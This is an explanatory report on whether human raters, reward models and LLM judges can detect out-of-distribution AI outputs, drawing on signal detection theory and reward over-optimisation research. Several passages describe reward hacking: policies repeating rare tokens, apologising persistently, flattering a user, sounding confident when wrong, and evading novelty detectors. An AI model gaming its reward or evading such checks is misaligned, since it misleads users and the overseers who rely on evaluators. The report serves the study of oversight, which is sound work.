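# Can human raters or reward models reliably detect out-of-distribution AI outputs?

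## What makes an AI output out of distribution, and why would an evaluator need to notice?

The evaluator of a language model's output may be a person paid to rate responses, a reward model (a neural network trained on such ratings to score any response), or an LLM judge (a large language model, or LLM, prompted to assess an output). Developers use evaluators' judgements to train models and to choose between finished ones. These judgements are most trustworthy when the output resembles material on which someone has checked the evaluator, and usually nobody knows how much less trustworthy they are on other material.

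An output is *out of distribution* (OOD) when it would be rare or absent under a stated reference distribution, which is the body of outputs it is compared with. The reference needs to be stated because the same reply can be OOD under one reference and ordinary under another, and detection studies use different references.

### Three reference distributions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it: p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For a given prompt x, the model therefore defines a distribution π(y | x) over responses y.

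Whether an output is rare depends on how often outputs of its kind turn up, and deciding what counts as the same kind requires choosing features, such as topic, length, tone or method of argument. The probability of the exact text is not enough, because any particular 300-word answer is extremely improbable, even an ordinary one. Averaging over tokens does not solve the problem either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summariser on BBC news articles and found that its perplexity, a measure of how improbable its output is per token, was lower on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than on BBC articles.

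An output can be out of distribution relative to the generator's training data (the text the model learned from), the generator's usual output (what it normally writes for users), or the evaluator's own training data or experience. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on training from human feedback, reproduces a reply that is ordinary by some of these standards and strange by others. A user asks an early chatbot how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), and the chatbot refuses, saying it is wrong to harm processes "or any other living being". Chatbots often refused like this in 2023, so the reply was ordinary for the generator. It would be very strange in human writing about Linux, where people just give the command. The reply would be familiar to a rater who had seen dozens of such refusals over months of reading chatbot transcripts, but not to a new rater.

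### Human writing as a stand-in

Most tests of human raters use human writing as the reference, because no rater can hold a training corpus in mind. Human writing is a reasonable substitute because developers pretrain a model on a huge corpus, mostly written by people, by making that text as probable as possible. A model that fitted the corpus perfectly would produce each kind of text as often as the corpus contains it. So if a rater can tell a model's text from the corpus, the rater has found a departure from the training distribution.

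Post-training weakens the argument. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes how training on ratings takes a model beyond imitating its data and shifts its output towards what raters score highly. This training also makes the output less diverse, an effect known as mode collapse. Each paragraph the model writes can then read like ordinary human prose while the whole collection is much less varied than one written by people, so a rater who reads only one paragraph can't detect the difference.

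Recent training corpora also contain AI text, so a phrase that sounds like a chatbot may be common in a newer model's data. Commissioning new text or labels from people may not solve this, because, as Casper and colleagues note, knowledge workers increasingly use chatbots for such work. The human passages in any experiment, such as a few hundred student essays, are also only a small part of what a model learned from. Success at telling AI text from those essays mainly shows that the text differs from the essays, and is only weak evidence that it differs from the training distribution.

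### From ratings to a score, and from the score to new outputs

Raters mostly compare. They see two responses to one prompt and pick the better. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback: asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma" and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second. Developers then fit a reward model r to many such choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

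P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter, so a score has no meaning on its own. The formula also has no term for unfamiliarity, and the network returns a single number for any text.

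Developers use the score in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, they sample N responses and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the model (the "policy") to produce high-scoring responses more often, usually while subtracting a penalty for its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, so the penalty crudely discourages output that is OOD relative to what the starting model usually produces.

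Either way, the reward model ends up scoring responses unlike the ones that raters compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the resulting "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's output.

Suppose 99 in 100 candidate responses are of a familiar kind. Their true quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the score's error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The remaining 1 in 100 are unfamiliar and poor, with a true quality of −1, and the score's error on them has a standard deviation of 3. If the highest-scoring of N = 10 responses is selected, it is almost always familiar, and its true quality averages about 1.5. With N = 100, the average rises to about 2.1. With N = 1,000, an unfamiliar response wins slightly more than half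 the time, and average true quality drops to about 1, although the winning score is higher than before. Unfamiliar responses are still 1 in 100 candidates, but a larger sample is more likely to include one with an error large enough to give it the highest score.

This rise and fall is over-optimisation: pushing a reward model's score up until true quality declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurement, with models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

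- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α reflects the early gain and β the decay. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The team chose the curve's form using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it still held at N = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to responses leaving the proxy's training distribution. They show that if the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher expected gold score, though by a smaller amount, so such noise can't explain the decline. But if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy learns that longer is better, and optimisation lengthens responses past the point where that holds. This explanation is inferred from the shape of the curve. KL divergence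 measures the drift of the whole policy, not of any single response.

More recent work ties the turning point to the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and in the paper's theory the KL divergence that the data can support is roughly the logarithm itself. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise that limit by only about 2.3 units. In best-of-N, where the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, that allows about ten times as many candidates. The proof bears on OOD outputs because it uses a simplified model in which the qualities of different responses are independent, so a response that appears in no comparison has only average expected quality,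 whatever score it receives. This is pessimistic, since real reward models do generalise from one response to another. Both studies use a gold model in place of people, so neither captures errors in human labels.

The problem also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to these methods as to reinforcement learning. But drift does not always make a score unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run on a small model in which the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, although the policy's answers kept changing. That run lasted 100 steps and used questions with an answer key.

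### Unusual, bad, misjudged

It is easy to run together whether an output is unusual, whether it is bad, and whether the evaluator's verdict on it is wrong.

Suppose a student asks why the square root of 2 is irrational. Textbooks nearly always argue from odd and even numbers. A response might instead start with a right-angled triangle that has two equal sides. It could show that if all the sides were whole numbers, there would have to be a smaller triangle of the same kind, then a smaller one still, and conclude that no such triangle exists. This proof is unusual but sound. Raters may wrongly mark it down, but only if they cannot follow it.

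"Jacob Zuma" is the reverse case. Zuma was president until 2018, and older text often describes him that way. The answer is short, fluent, familiar and wrong, so even a perfect detector of unusual outputs would miss errors like it. The rater in PRISM judged it correctly, but raters do not always catch such errors. Casper and colleagues note that models trained on ratings can sound confident when they are mistaken, and that this can earn them better ratings. They also cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

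Not all over-optimisation is an out-of-distribution problem. A reward model learns what raters approve of, and raters can approve of ordinary responses that don't benefit the user. Lambert cites the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the chatbot applauded a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Preference data that overweights being supportive can reinforce such flattery even when the text isn't unusual. By contrast, he also mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores, and anyone would find those outputs odd.

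Many cases lie in between. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologised persistently and training collapsed. The problem was how often the policy apologised, and an evaluator who saw only one such response might notice nothing, because an apology is ordinary English.

### What shifts, and how far

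In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) distinguish *prompt shift*, where the prompts differ from those in the reward model's training data, from *response shift*, where the prompts are similar but the responses come from a different source. To study prompt shift, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news. For response shift, they kept the prompts and had another language model answer them. New users and new uses cause prompt shift. Optimisation causes response shift even when the prompts stay the same, so response shift is more worrying for anyone who trains against a score.

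The size of the departure also matters. Near-OOD cases differ slightly from the reference, while far-OOD cases differ greatly. For the BBC summariser, Ren and colleagues counted articles from other news publishers as near-OOD, and Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues as far-OOD. These labels describe the input documents, and a small shift in the input can still lead to a large fault in the output. For some CNN articles, which were near-OOD, the entire summary was "All images are copyrighted".

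### Why an optimiser finds the errors

The case for evaluators that notice OOD outputs rests largely on an argument about search. Even if human feedback were always right, it would be expensive, so a developer would buy a limited amount, fit a reward model to it, and train a system to get high scores from that model. The reward model would be accurate on the kinds of outputs that received feedback and wrong on some of the others. Because the range of outputs without feedback is enormous, the model can easily score one of them higher than any good output that people have seen, and a strong enough search for the highest score will find it. Image classifiers show this on a small scale. Adjusting a picture step by step to maximize a classifier's "dog" score does not produce a picture of a dog.

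Casper and colleagues make the same point about current practice, that the reward model tends to be inaccurate on off-distribution outputs and the policy learns to produce exactly those outputs. The usual remedy is to collect fresh labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under some simplifying assumptions, splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd log k. Fresh labels help when the drift is gradual and early mistakes do little harm. They help much less with a system that can plan, because it could work out a high-scoring course of action without trying it, and the first attempt might already do the damage.

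How serious this is depends on how well reward models generalise compared with how hard the system searches for high-scoring outputs. The outputs that a good reward model scores highest may be close enough to what people want. If they aren't, one obvious safeguard is to penalise or set aside outputs that look unlike the reward model's training data. Detecting that an output is new is easier than judging how good it is. But optimisation then also favours outputs that evade the detector, and a penalty on novelty applies to the unfamiliar proof about the square root of 2 as much as to the repeated rare tokens.

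## How is the ability to tell outputs apart separated from a leaning towards one answer?

A rater who catches 84% of unusual outputs may be good at recognizing them, or may flag most outputs of any kind. To tell which, we also need to know how often the same rater flags ordinary outputs. Signal detection theory uses these two rates to estimate how well the rater can tell the two kinds of output apart and, separately, how readily the rater flags outputs. The theory dates from the early 1950s, and researchers have since applied it to hearing, memory, X-ray reading and baggage screening.

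### Two curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that an evaluator condenses everything they notice about an item into a single number. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy street who combines a sound like footsteps, a faint smell of perfume and a dim outline into one impression of how strong the evidence is that a person is there. For a rater reading a chatbot's reply, the number is how odd the reply seems. The theory assumes that the numbers for ordinary replies form a bell curve. OOD replies seem odder on average, so their curve lies further to the right, but the curves overlap because some ordinary replies seem odder than some OOD ones. The rater sets a threshold and flags every reply above it.

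The hit rate H is the share of the OOD curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the ordinary curve above it. Raising the threshold lowers both. An experimenter sees only H and F, but can work back from them to the curves with the function z(p), which gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p lies. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

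- d' = z(H) − z(F), and
- c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those centres. A rater with a positive c is reluctant to flag outputs, and one with a negative c flags them readily.

Suppose three raters each read 100 OOD replies and 100 ordinary ones.

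| Rater | OOD replies flagged | Ordinary replies flagged | Total flagged | Correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 50 | 134 | 67% | about 1 | about −0.5 |
| B | 50 | 16 | 66 | 67% | about 1 | about +0.5 |
| C | 69 | 31 | 100 | 69% | about 1 | 0 |

Raters A, B and C tell ordinary and OOD replies apart equally well, but they use different thresholds. With ordinary replies centred on 0 and OOD replies on 1, A's threshold is at 0, B's is at 1 and C's is halfway between. A therefore flags twice as many replies as B, and would seem much the better rater if only catches were counted. If B catches too few OOD replies, the remedy is to ask B to flag more readily, which will make B's results look like A's.

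A and B have similar percentages correct only because the test had equal numbers of each kind. If 100 replies in 1,000 were OOD, A would be right 53% of the time and B 81%. Even with equal numbers, percent correct can mislead. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on signal detection theory compares two people on a memory test for faces. One recognises 84% of the faces seen before but also reports having seen 16% of the new ones. The other's rates are 98% and 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d' of 2. Teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give percent correct with equal numbers as 0.5 + (H − F)/2, so it depends on the difference between the raw rates. By contrast, d' depends on distances on the bell curve, where going from 84% to 98% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 84%.

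A test that contains only one kind of item cannot separate d' from c. Someone who answers "AI" to 25 AI-written texts out of 25 may be an expert or may answer "AI" to everything. The OECS entry describes relying on such a test as a surprisingly common mistake. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), which uses human-made content as the reference, found that participants who judged social media posts leaned towards calling them human-made. They may have half suspected some of the AI posts they missed.

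Leanings can also drift. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) note in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to report a fault. This finding has led to remedies that would fail if the cause were a declining ability to tell faulty items from sound ones. Someone who has been rating chatbot replies all afternoon may also become less willing to report a fault.

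A leaning can be the right choice. Suppose OOD and ordinary replies are equally common, and a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss. Landy derives the threshold that minimizes expected loss, which in this case has c = ln(2)/d'. For a rater with a d' of 1, that is 0.69, and at that threshold the rater catches 42% of the OOD replies and wrongly flags 12% of the ordinary ones. For a rater with a d' of 2, the best c is only 0.35. Two raters can therefore differ in c even if they weigh the two errors in the same way. The best threshold also depends on how rare OOD replies are.

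The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z becomes infinite. A rater who catches 10 OOD replies out of 10 would presumably miss a few in a thousand, so the usual correction moves extreme rates slightly towards 0.5. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, replaces an extreme hit rate with (hits + 0.5)/(N + 1), where N is the number of AI teammates judged, and treats false alarms in the same way. With this correction, the highest possible d' depends on the number of items. A perfect rater scores about 3.4 with 10 items of each kind and about 5.2 with 100, so very high values of d' partly reflect the size of the test.

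### Every threshold at once

One rater could produce all three rows of the table. Suppose someone grades each reply as clearly ordinary, probably ordinary, probably OOD or clearly OOD. In that order, the grades go to 16, 15, 19 and 50 of the 100 OOD replies, and to 50, 19, 15 and 16 of the 100 ordinary replies. If only "clearly OOD" counts as a flag, the rates match B's. If "probably OOD" counts too, they match C's. If everything except "clearly ordinary" counts, they match A's.

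The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and A, B and C are three points on one such curve. If an evaluator cannot tell the items apart, the curve is the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The better the evaluator, the more the curve bulges towards the corner where the evaluator flags every OOD item and raises no false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) is therefore 0.5 at chance and 1 for a perfect evaluator.

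The AUC has another, more direct meaning. Take every possible pair of one OOD item and one ordinary item, and count the share in which the OOD item has the higher score. That share is the AUC, with ties counted as half. This makes the measure convenient for reward models and other automatic scorers, which have no threshold until someone chooses one. If both curves are normal and have the same width, the AUC converts to d' by

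d' = √2 · z(AUC),

so an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d' of 1.

Graded answers can show an ability that yes/no answers do not. In a pilot for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial language models judged whether German group-chat messages came from a person or an AI. Short messages that students had written for a course served as the human reference. Each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI under every prompt tried. But the confidence ratings of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an AUC of between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, equivalent to a d' of about 0.7 to 1.8. It tended to rate the AI messages as more AI-like than the human ones, but its threshold for saying "AI" was very high.

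"Not sure" is also a graded answer, and dropping it can inflate d'. The study of AI teammates offered that option and left those answers out when calculating d'. If the two middle grades in the example above had been "not sure" and the analyst had dropped them, the rater would have flagged 50 of the remaining 66 OOD replies and 16 of the remaining 66 ordinary replies. That gives a d' of 1.4 for a rater whose true value is 1. Treating "not sure" as a middle grade keeps the information and avoids this inflation.

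An AUC can also fall below 0.5, which makes d' negative. In Laubrock's pilot this happened to the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, whose AUCs ran from 0.20 to 0.34 (a d' of about −1.2 to −0.6). It tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. A leaning towards one answer cannot cause this because, as Laubrock points out, a leaning towards "human" shifts the threshold for all texts alike and leaves their order unchanged. A judge that called everything human would have a d' of 0. Once chance in a small sample and people mixing up the answer buttons are ruled out, as Stanislaw and Todorov advise, a negative value means that the judge takes signs of AI writing for signs of human writing, or the reverse. A reader might, for instance, treat mentions of personal experience as a mark of human writing, and then meet a model prompted to sound personal and people who write drily.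 Such a judge's ratings are still informative, since reversing GPT-5.4-mini's would give AUCs of 0.66 to 0.80, but nobody could know to reverse them without a set of messages whose authors were known.

### When one curve is wider

If the two curves differ in width, d' changes when the threshold moves, although it is meant to stay constant. The widths are likely to differ for OOD outputs because these range from near-OOD to far-OOD. Suppose ordinary replies have a mean oddness of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and OOD replies have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2. A rater with a threshold at 0 has a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, for a d' of 0.75. With a threshold at 2, the same rater has rates of 40% and 2%, for a d' of 1.75. The rater's ability would seem to have more than doubled when the rater had only become more cautious, and the AUC is 0.75 in both cases.

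Graded answers can reveal this problem, which a single hit rate and false-alarm rate cannot. Plotting z of the hit rate against z of the false-alarm rate at each threshold gives the z-ROC. If the curves are normal, the z-ROC is a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the ordinary items divided by that of the OOD items, or 0.5 in the example. Szalma and Hancock, in *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*, repeat the standard advice not to use d' when the slope differs from 1.

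Language models can depart a long way from 1. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small open models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which are tuned to follow instructions, and the Llama-3 base model, which is not. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures (the temperature sets how random the choice of each token is), for a total of 168,000 trials. Correct answers were the "signal", incorrect answers were the "noise", and the evidence was the average log-probability per token that a model gave its own answer. The study therefore measures how well a model's probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than how well OOD outputs can be detected.

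Cacioli reports a slope below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, with a range of 0.52 to 0.84. The slope for human recognition memory is typically about 0.80. Mistral's slope of 0.57 at a temperature of 1 implies that the evidence for its correct answers was about 1.75 times as spread out as for its incorrect ones. Cacioli suggests that the evidence for correct answers varies more because some are well learned and others barely learned, while wrong answers are best guesses with middling probabilities.

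Allowing for unequal widths did not settle which model discriminated best. Cacioli fitted curves with separate widths and calculated d_a, a version of d' for that case. If the curves really are normal, d_a should equal √2 · z(AUC). At a temperature of 1 on one question set, the figures were:

| Model | AUC | √2 · z(AUC) | Fitted d_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 base | 0.836 | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.773 | 1.06 | 1.39 |
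| Mistral-Instruct | 0.713 | 0.80 | 1.97 |

Mistral is the best of the three by d_a and the worst by AUC. Cacioli warns that Mistral's d_a is unreliable because some of the bins used to build the curve held few answers. Different binning lowers it to between 1.45 and 1.59, still about twice what the AUC implies. The AUC is the safer measure because it assumes nothing about the shape of the curves, and it contradicts Cacioli's conclusion that Mistral discriminates better than Llama-3-Instruct. A hand check also found that the automatic scoring often marked correct answers as wrong, so the absolute values deserve little weight.

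Cacioli expected temperature to act like a change of threshold, without affecting sensitivity, but the AUC rose with temperature in every case. For the Llama-3 base model, it rose from 0.75 at the lowest temperature to 0.86 at the highest. Right and wrong answers had become easier to separate by their probabilities, even though the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes the answers themselves as well as their probabilities, so the AUC at each setting was calculated on a different set of answers.

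Cacioli also compared the probabilities a model assigned to correct answers with those it assigned to its own wrong answers, and found no separation in most conditions. When the same correct answers were compared with randomly drawn wrong answers, sensitivity (d_a) was 1.7 to 3.4. The models' own errors were fluent, and so about as probable as the correct answers. Sensitivity depends on which two sets of items are compared, so an experimenter can make it large or small by choosing the comparison set. This is another reason to name the reference distribution.

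All these measures also assume that each item is either OOD or not. Szalma and Hancock study a version of the theory that drops this assumption, for cases such as a baggage screener who sees a letter opener, which is partly like a weapon. Each item and each response gets a degree of membership between 0 and 1. If a reply counts as 0.5 OOD and the rater's response is 0.83, the trial adds 0.5 to the hits and 0.33 to the false alarms. In their experiments, this method gave higher sensitivity scores where membership was ambiguous. It would suit near-OOD outputs, but it first needs a trustworthy way to decide how far OOD each output is, which would already be a good detector.

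### Asking which of two

In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), the rater sees an ordinary reply and an OOD reply and must say which is the OOD one. The rater only has to pick the odder of the two and no longer needs to decide how odd is odd enough. Mistakes happen when the ordinary reply seems odder by chance. The gap between the two impressions averages d', and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent impressions add up. So for a rater with no preference for either position,

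proportion correct = Φ(d'/√2),

where Φ is the reverse of z and gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. A d' of 1 gives 76%, the figure that *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* also uses. Rater C, who judges replies one at a time with no leaning, gets 69% with the same d'. The extra seven points come from having two items to go on, and they say nothing about skill. A and B would also be expected to score 76%, since their different thresholds no longer matter. The figure equals the AUC because both are the chance that an OOD item seems odder than an ordinary one.

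Forced choice replaces the leaning towards "OOD" or "ordinary" with a possible leaning towards the first or second item, which *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls position bias. Suppose a rater with a d' of 1 says "the first" unless the second reply seems odder by more than one standard deviation. This rater is right 92% of the time when the OOD reply comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, or 71% overall if each order is used in half the trials. With that balance, the experimenter can still recover d'. If "the first" counts as a flag, the hit rate is 0.92 and the false-alarm rate is 0.50, so d' is (z(0.92) − z(0.50))/√2, or about 1. The order should also be balanced when language models are the raters, since GPT-4 strongly favoured the first of two answers in a test by Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*.

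Balancing the order corrects for a steady preference for one position, but not for habits that depend on earlier trials. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* cites an old report that observers tended to avoid the position where they had just been right, and another that observers repeated their responses. These habits lower the score, so a rater's 2AFC result may understate what the rater can perceive. The evidence comes from simple perception experiments and may not apply to people who read paragraphs, though a rater who judges hundreds of pairs a day has many chances to fall into such habits.

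The bigger limitation is that in a forced choice the rater knows that one of the items is OOD, which a rater at work does not. Someone may correctly pick the odder of two replies without finding either odd enough to report, so 2AFC doesn't measure the criterion c, which determines how many OOD outputs the rater would flag. The second reply also gives the rater a sample of the reference distribution to compare against. A rater who sees only one reply has to compare it with a memory of what replies are usually like, which may be vague or out of date.

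The comparisons that developers collect for reward models look like forced-choice trials, but raters judge which response is better, and usually both responses come from models. The rater has to choose one even if both are OOD or neither is. A rater's reliability on such pairs is therefore little evidence of whether they would notice that both responses were strange.

### Tests that leave the difference unnamed

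2AFC also requires the experimenter to name the target, such as the AI text or the reply that a chatbot would not normally give. A rater may notice that something is off but be unable to say what, or may have a wrong idea of what AI text looks like. Two other tests avoid naming the difference. In a *same-different* test, the rater sees two items and says whether they are of the same kind. In an *odd-one-out* test, the rater sees three items, two of one kind and one of the other, and picks the one that does not belong.

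These tests are harder at the same d'. The figures below assume normal curves of equal width, no leaning towards either answer, and equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs.

| Test | Question to the rater | Guessing | d' = 1 | d' = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item | Is this OOD? | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| 2AFC | Which of these two is OOD? | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Same-different | Are these two of the same kind? | 50% | 56–57% | 68–73% |
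| Odd one out of three | Which one differs from the others? | 33% | 42% | 60% |

A rater with a d' of 1 is right in three-quarters of forced choices but scores close to chance in a same-different test. An experimenter who ran only a few dozen same-different trials could easily conclude that the rater perceives no difference.

The same-different row has ranges because the score depends on how the rater compares the items. Some raters may classify each item as ordinary or OOD and then compare the two verdicts. Others may say "different" when their impressions of the two items differ enough. A score of 73% corresponds to a d' of 2.0 under the first method and about 2.4 under the second. *Detection Theory*, the standard handbook by Macmillan, Creelman and Hautus, covers designs like these, and a contents list published by the bookseller TextbookRush shows separate conversion tables for the two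 methods. Same-different tests also bring back a threshold, because the rater has to decide how large a gap counts as a difference, and a cautious rater will say "same" too often.

These tests are harder to run with texts than with musical tones, because any two essays differ in some way. A rater may choose the odd one out because it is shorter or about football. The experimenter has to match the items on topic and length or explain what "the same kind" means, but a detailed explanation starts to tell the rater which difference to look for. When the items are well matched, these tests come closer than 2AFC to measuring what an overseer would want to know about unforeseen faults, because nobody has to describe the fault in advance.

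Values of d' from different studies are comparable only if the design and the formula match. Some forced-choice studies report z(H) − z(F) without dividing by √2, which makes d' about 1.4 times as large as the yes/no value. Zhao and colleagues do this, so the 1.36 they report for people picking out GPT-4's answers is about 0.96 on the yes/no scale. The sign convention for c also varies. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, treats a positive c as caution, as this report does. The OECS entry uses one sign in its text and the opposite sign in its tables.

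Even a correct conversion cannot make different items equivalent. Llama-3-Instruct had a d_a of 1.39 when Cacioli compared the probabilities of its right and wrong answers, and a d' of 3.31 when the model had to choose the right answer from four options. Part of that gap may come from the second test being too easy. The model got 97.5% correct, and near the ceiling one extra mistake changes d' a good deal. The wrong answers in the first test were also the model's own errors, while those in the second were options selected by the experimenter.

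## How well could a perfect evaluator do?

A rater's d' may be low because the rater misses clues or because there are few to find. One way to tell is to compare the rater with an *ideal observer*, a hypothetical evaluator who knows exactly how often every possible output occurs under both the reference distribution and the OOD one. Nobody has this knowledge for language, but the ideal observer's score is the highest that any human rater, reward model or LLM judge could achieve.

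### Judging one output

The ideal observer flags an output s as OOD if the ratio p(s)/q(s) is high enough, where p(s) is the output's probability under the OOD distribution and q(s) is its probability under the reference distribution. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule catches more OOD outputs at the same false-alarm rate.

Suppose an update changes how a chatbot replies to a certain kind of request, but replies of the same kind are worded alike before and after. The reference distribution is the chatbot's usual output.

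| Kind of reply | Usual output | After the update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Answer with caveats | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Refusal | 10% | 30% | 3 |

An observer who flags only refusals catches 30% of the new replies and wrongly flags 10% of the usual ones. No rule can achieve a gap of more than these 20 points. The largest possible gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate is the *total variation distance* (TV) between the two distributions:

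TV = ½ × the sum over all outputs of |p(s) − q(s)|.

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no output in common. Here it is ½(0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2.

At every threshold, then, the hit rate is at most the false-alarm rate plus TV, and it cannot exceed 1. The area under that limiting curve gives the bound that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved for any detector:

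AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.68. The ideal observer in the chatbot example reaches only 0.63, because only some pairs of distributions allow an observer to reach the ceiling. The observer would reach it if 20% of the replies in each set, old and new, contained something that never appeared in the other set, and the rest were indistinguishable.

An AUC of 0.9 requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.55 between AI and human text. A detector that catches 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89, so the two distributions would have to overlap very little.

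Nobody knows the TV between AI and human text, but any evaluator's results set a lower limit on it. Rater C in the previous section flagged 69% of OOD replies and 31% of ordinary ones, so, sampling error aside, the TV between those two sets of replies is at least 0.38. A rater who performs at chance doesn't show that the TV is small, because the text may contain clues that readers do not use.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder as models improve, since better models will imitate human writing more closely. They estimated the TV between the output of GPT-2 models and WebText, the kind of text GPT-2 was trained on, and found that it fell as the models grew. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Because this sorting can only hide differences between texts, the true distances are probably larger. The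 trend also comes from models trained only to imitate text. Once developers add training on ratings, a more capable model need not be closer to human writing.

### Judging a stream

The bound applies to a single output, but Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that an investigator often has many. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot, for example, can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and all come from one source, the TV between collections of n posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, so any fixed difference between single posts eventually becomes detectable, however small. The researchers put the number of samples needed at around 1/TV² (using the TV between single posts), multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the AUC required.

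Take a chatbot that ends 45% of its replies with an offer of further help, and a modified version that does so 55% of the time. If they differ in no other way, the TV is 0.1. From one reply, the ideal observer has an AUC of 0.55, which is barely better than guessing. From many replies, it can count the offers:

| Replies from one source | d' (approximate) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.92 |
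| 400 | 4 | 0.998 |

Doubling d' takes four times as many replies, so the number needed scales with 1/TV² rather than 1/TV. Some differences with the same TV need far fewer replies. If the modified chatbot used a phrase in 10% of its replies that the original never used, an evaluator who saw 25 replies would detect the change 93% of the time, with no false alarms. So 1/TV² describes hard cases like the 45% and 55% example, and the number is closer to 1/TV when the modified chatbot produces things the original never would.

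Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments, but these are weaker support than the mathematics. They compared GPT-2 continuations of news and Wikipedia passages with the human passages and estimated that the best detector's AUC rises from 58% for single words to 97% for six-word sequences. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because even two sets of human passages would share few six-word sequences and so look very different on this measure. In another test, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two passages from the same source instead of one. Under the previous section's assumption of equal bell curves, a second independent passage would raise the AUC from 73% to only about 81%, so something else probably helped, perhaps the way the team rebuilt its training set out of pairs.

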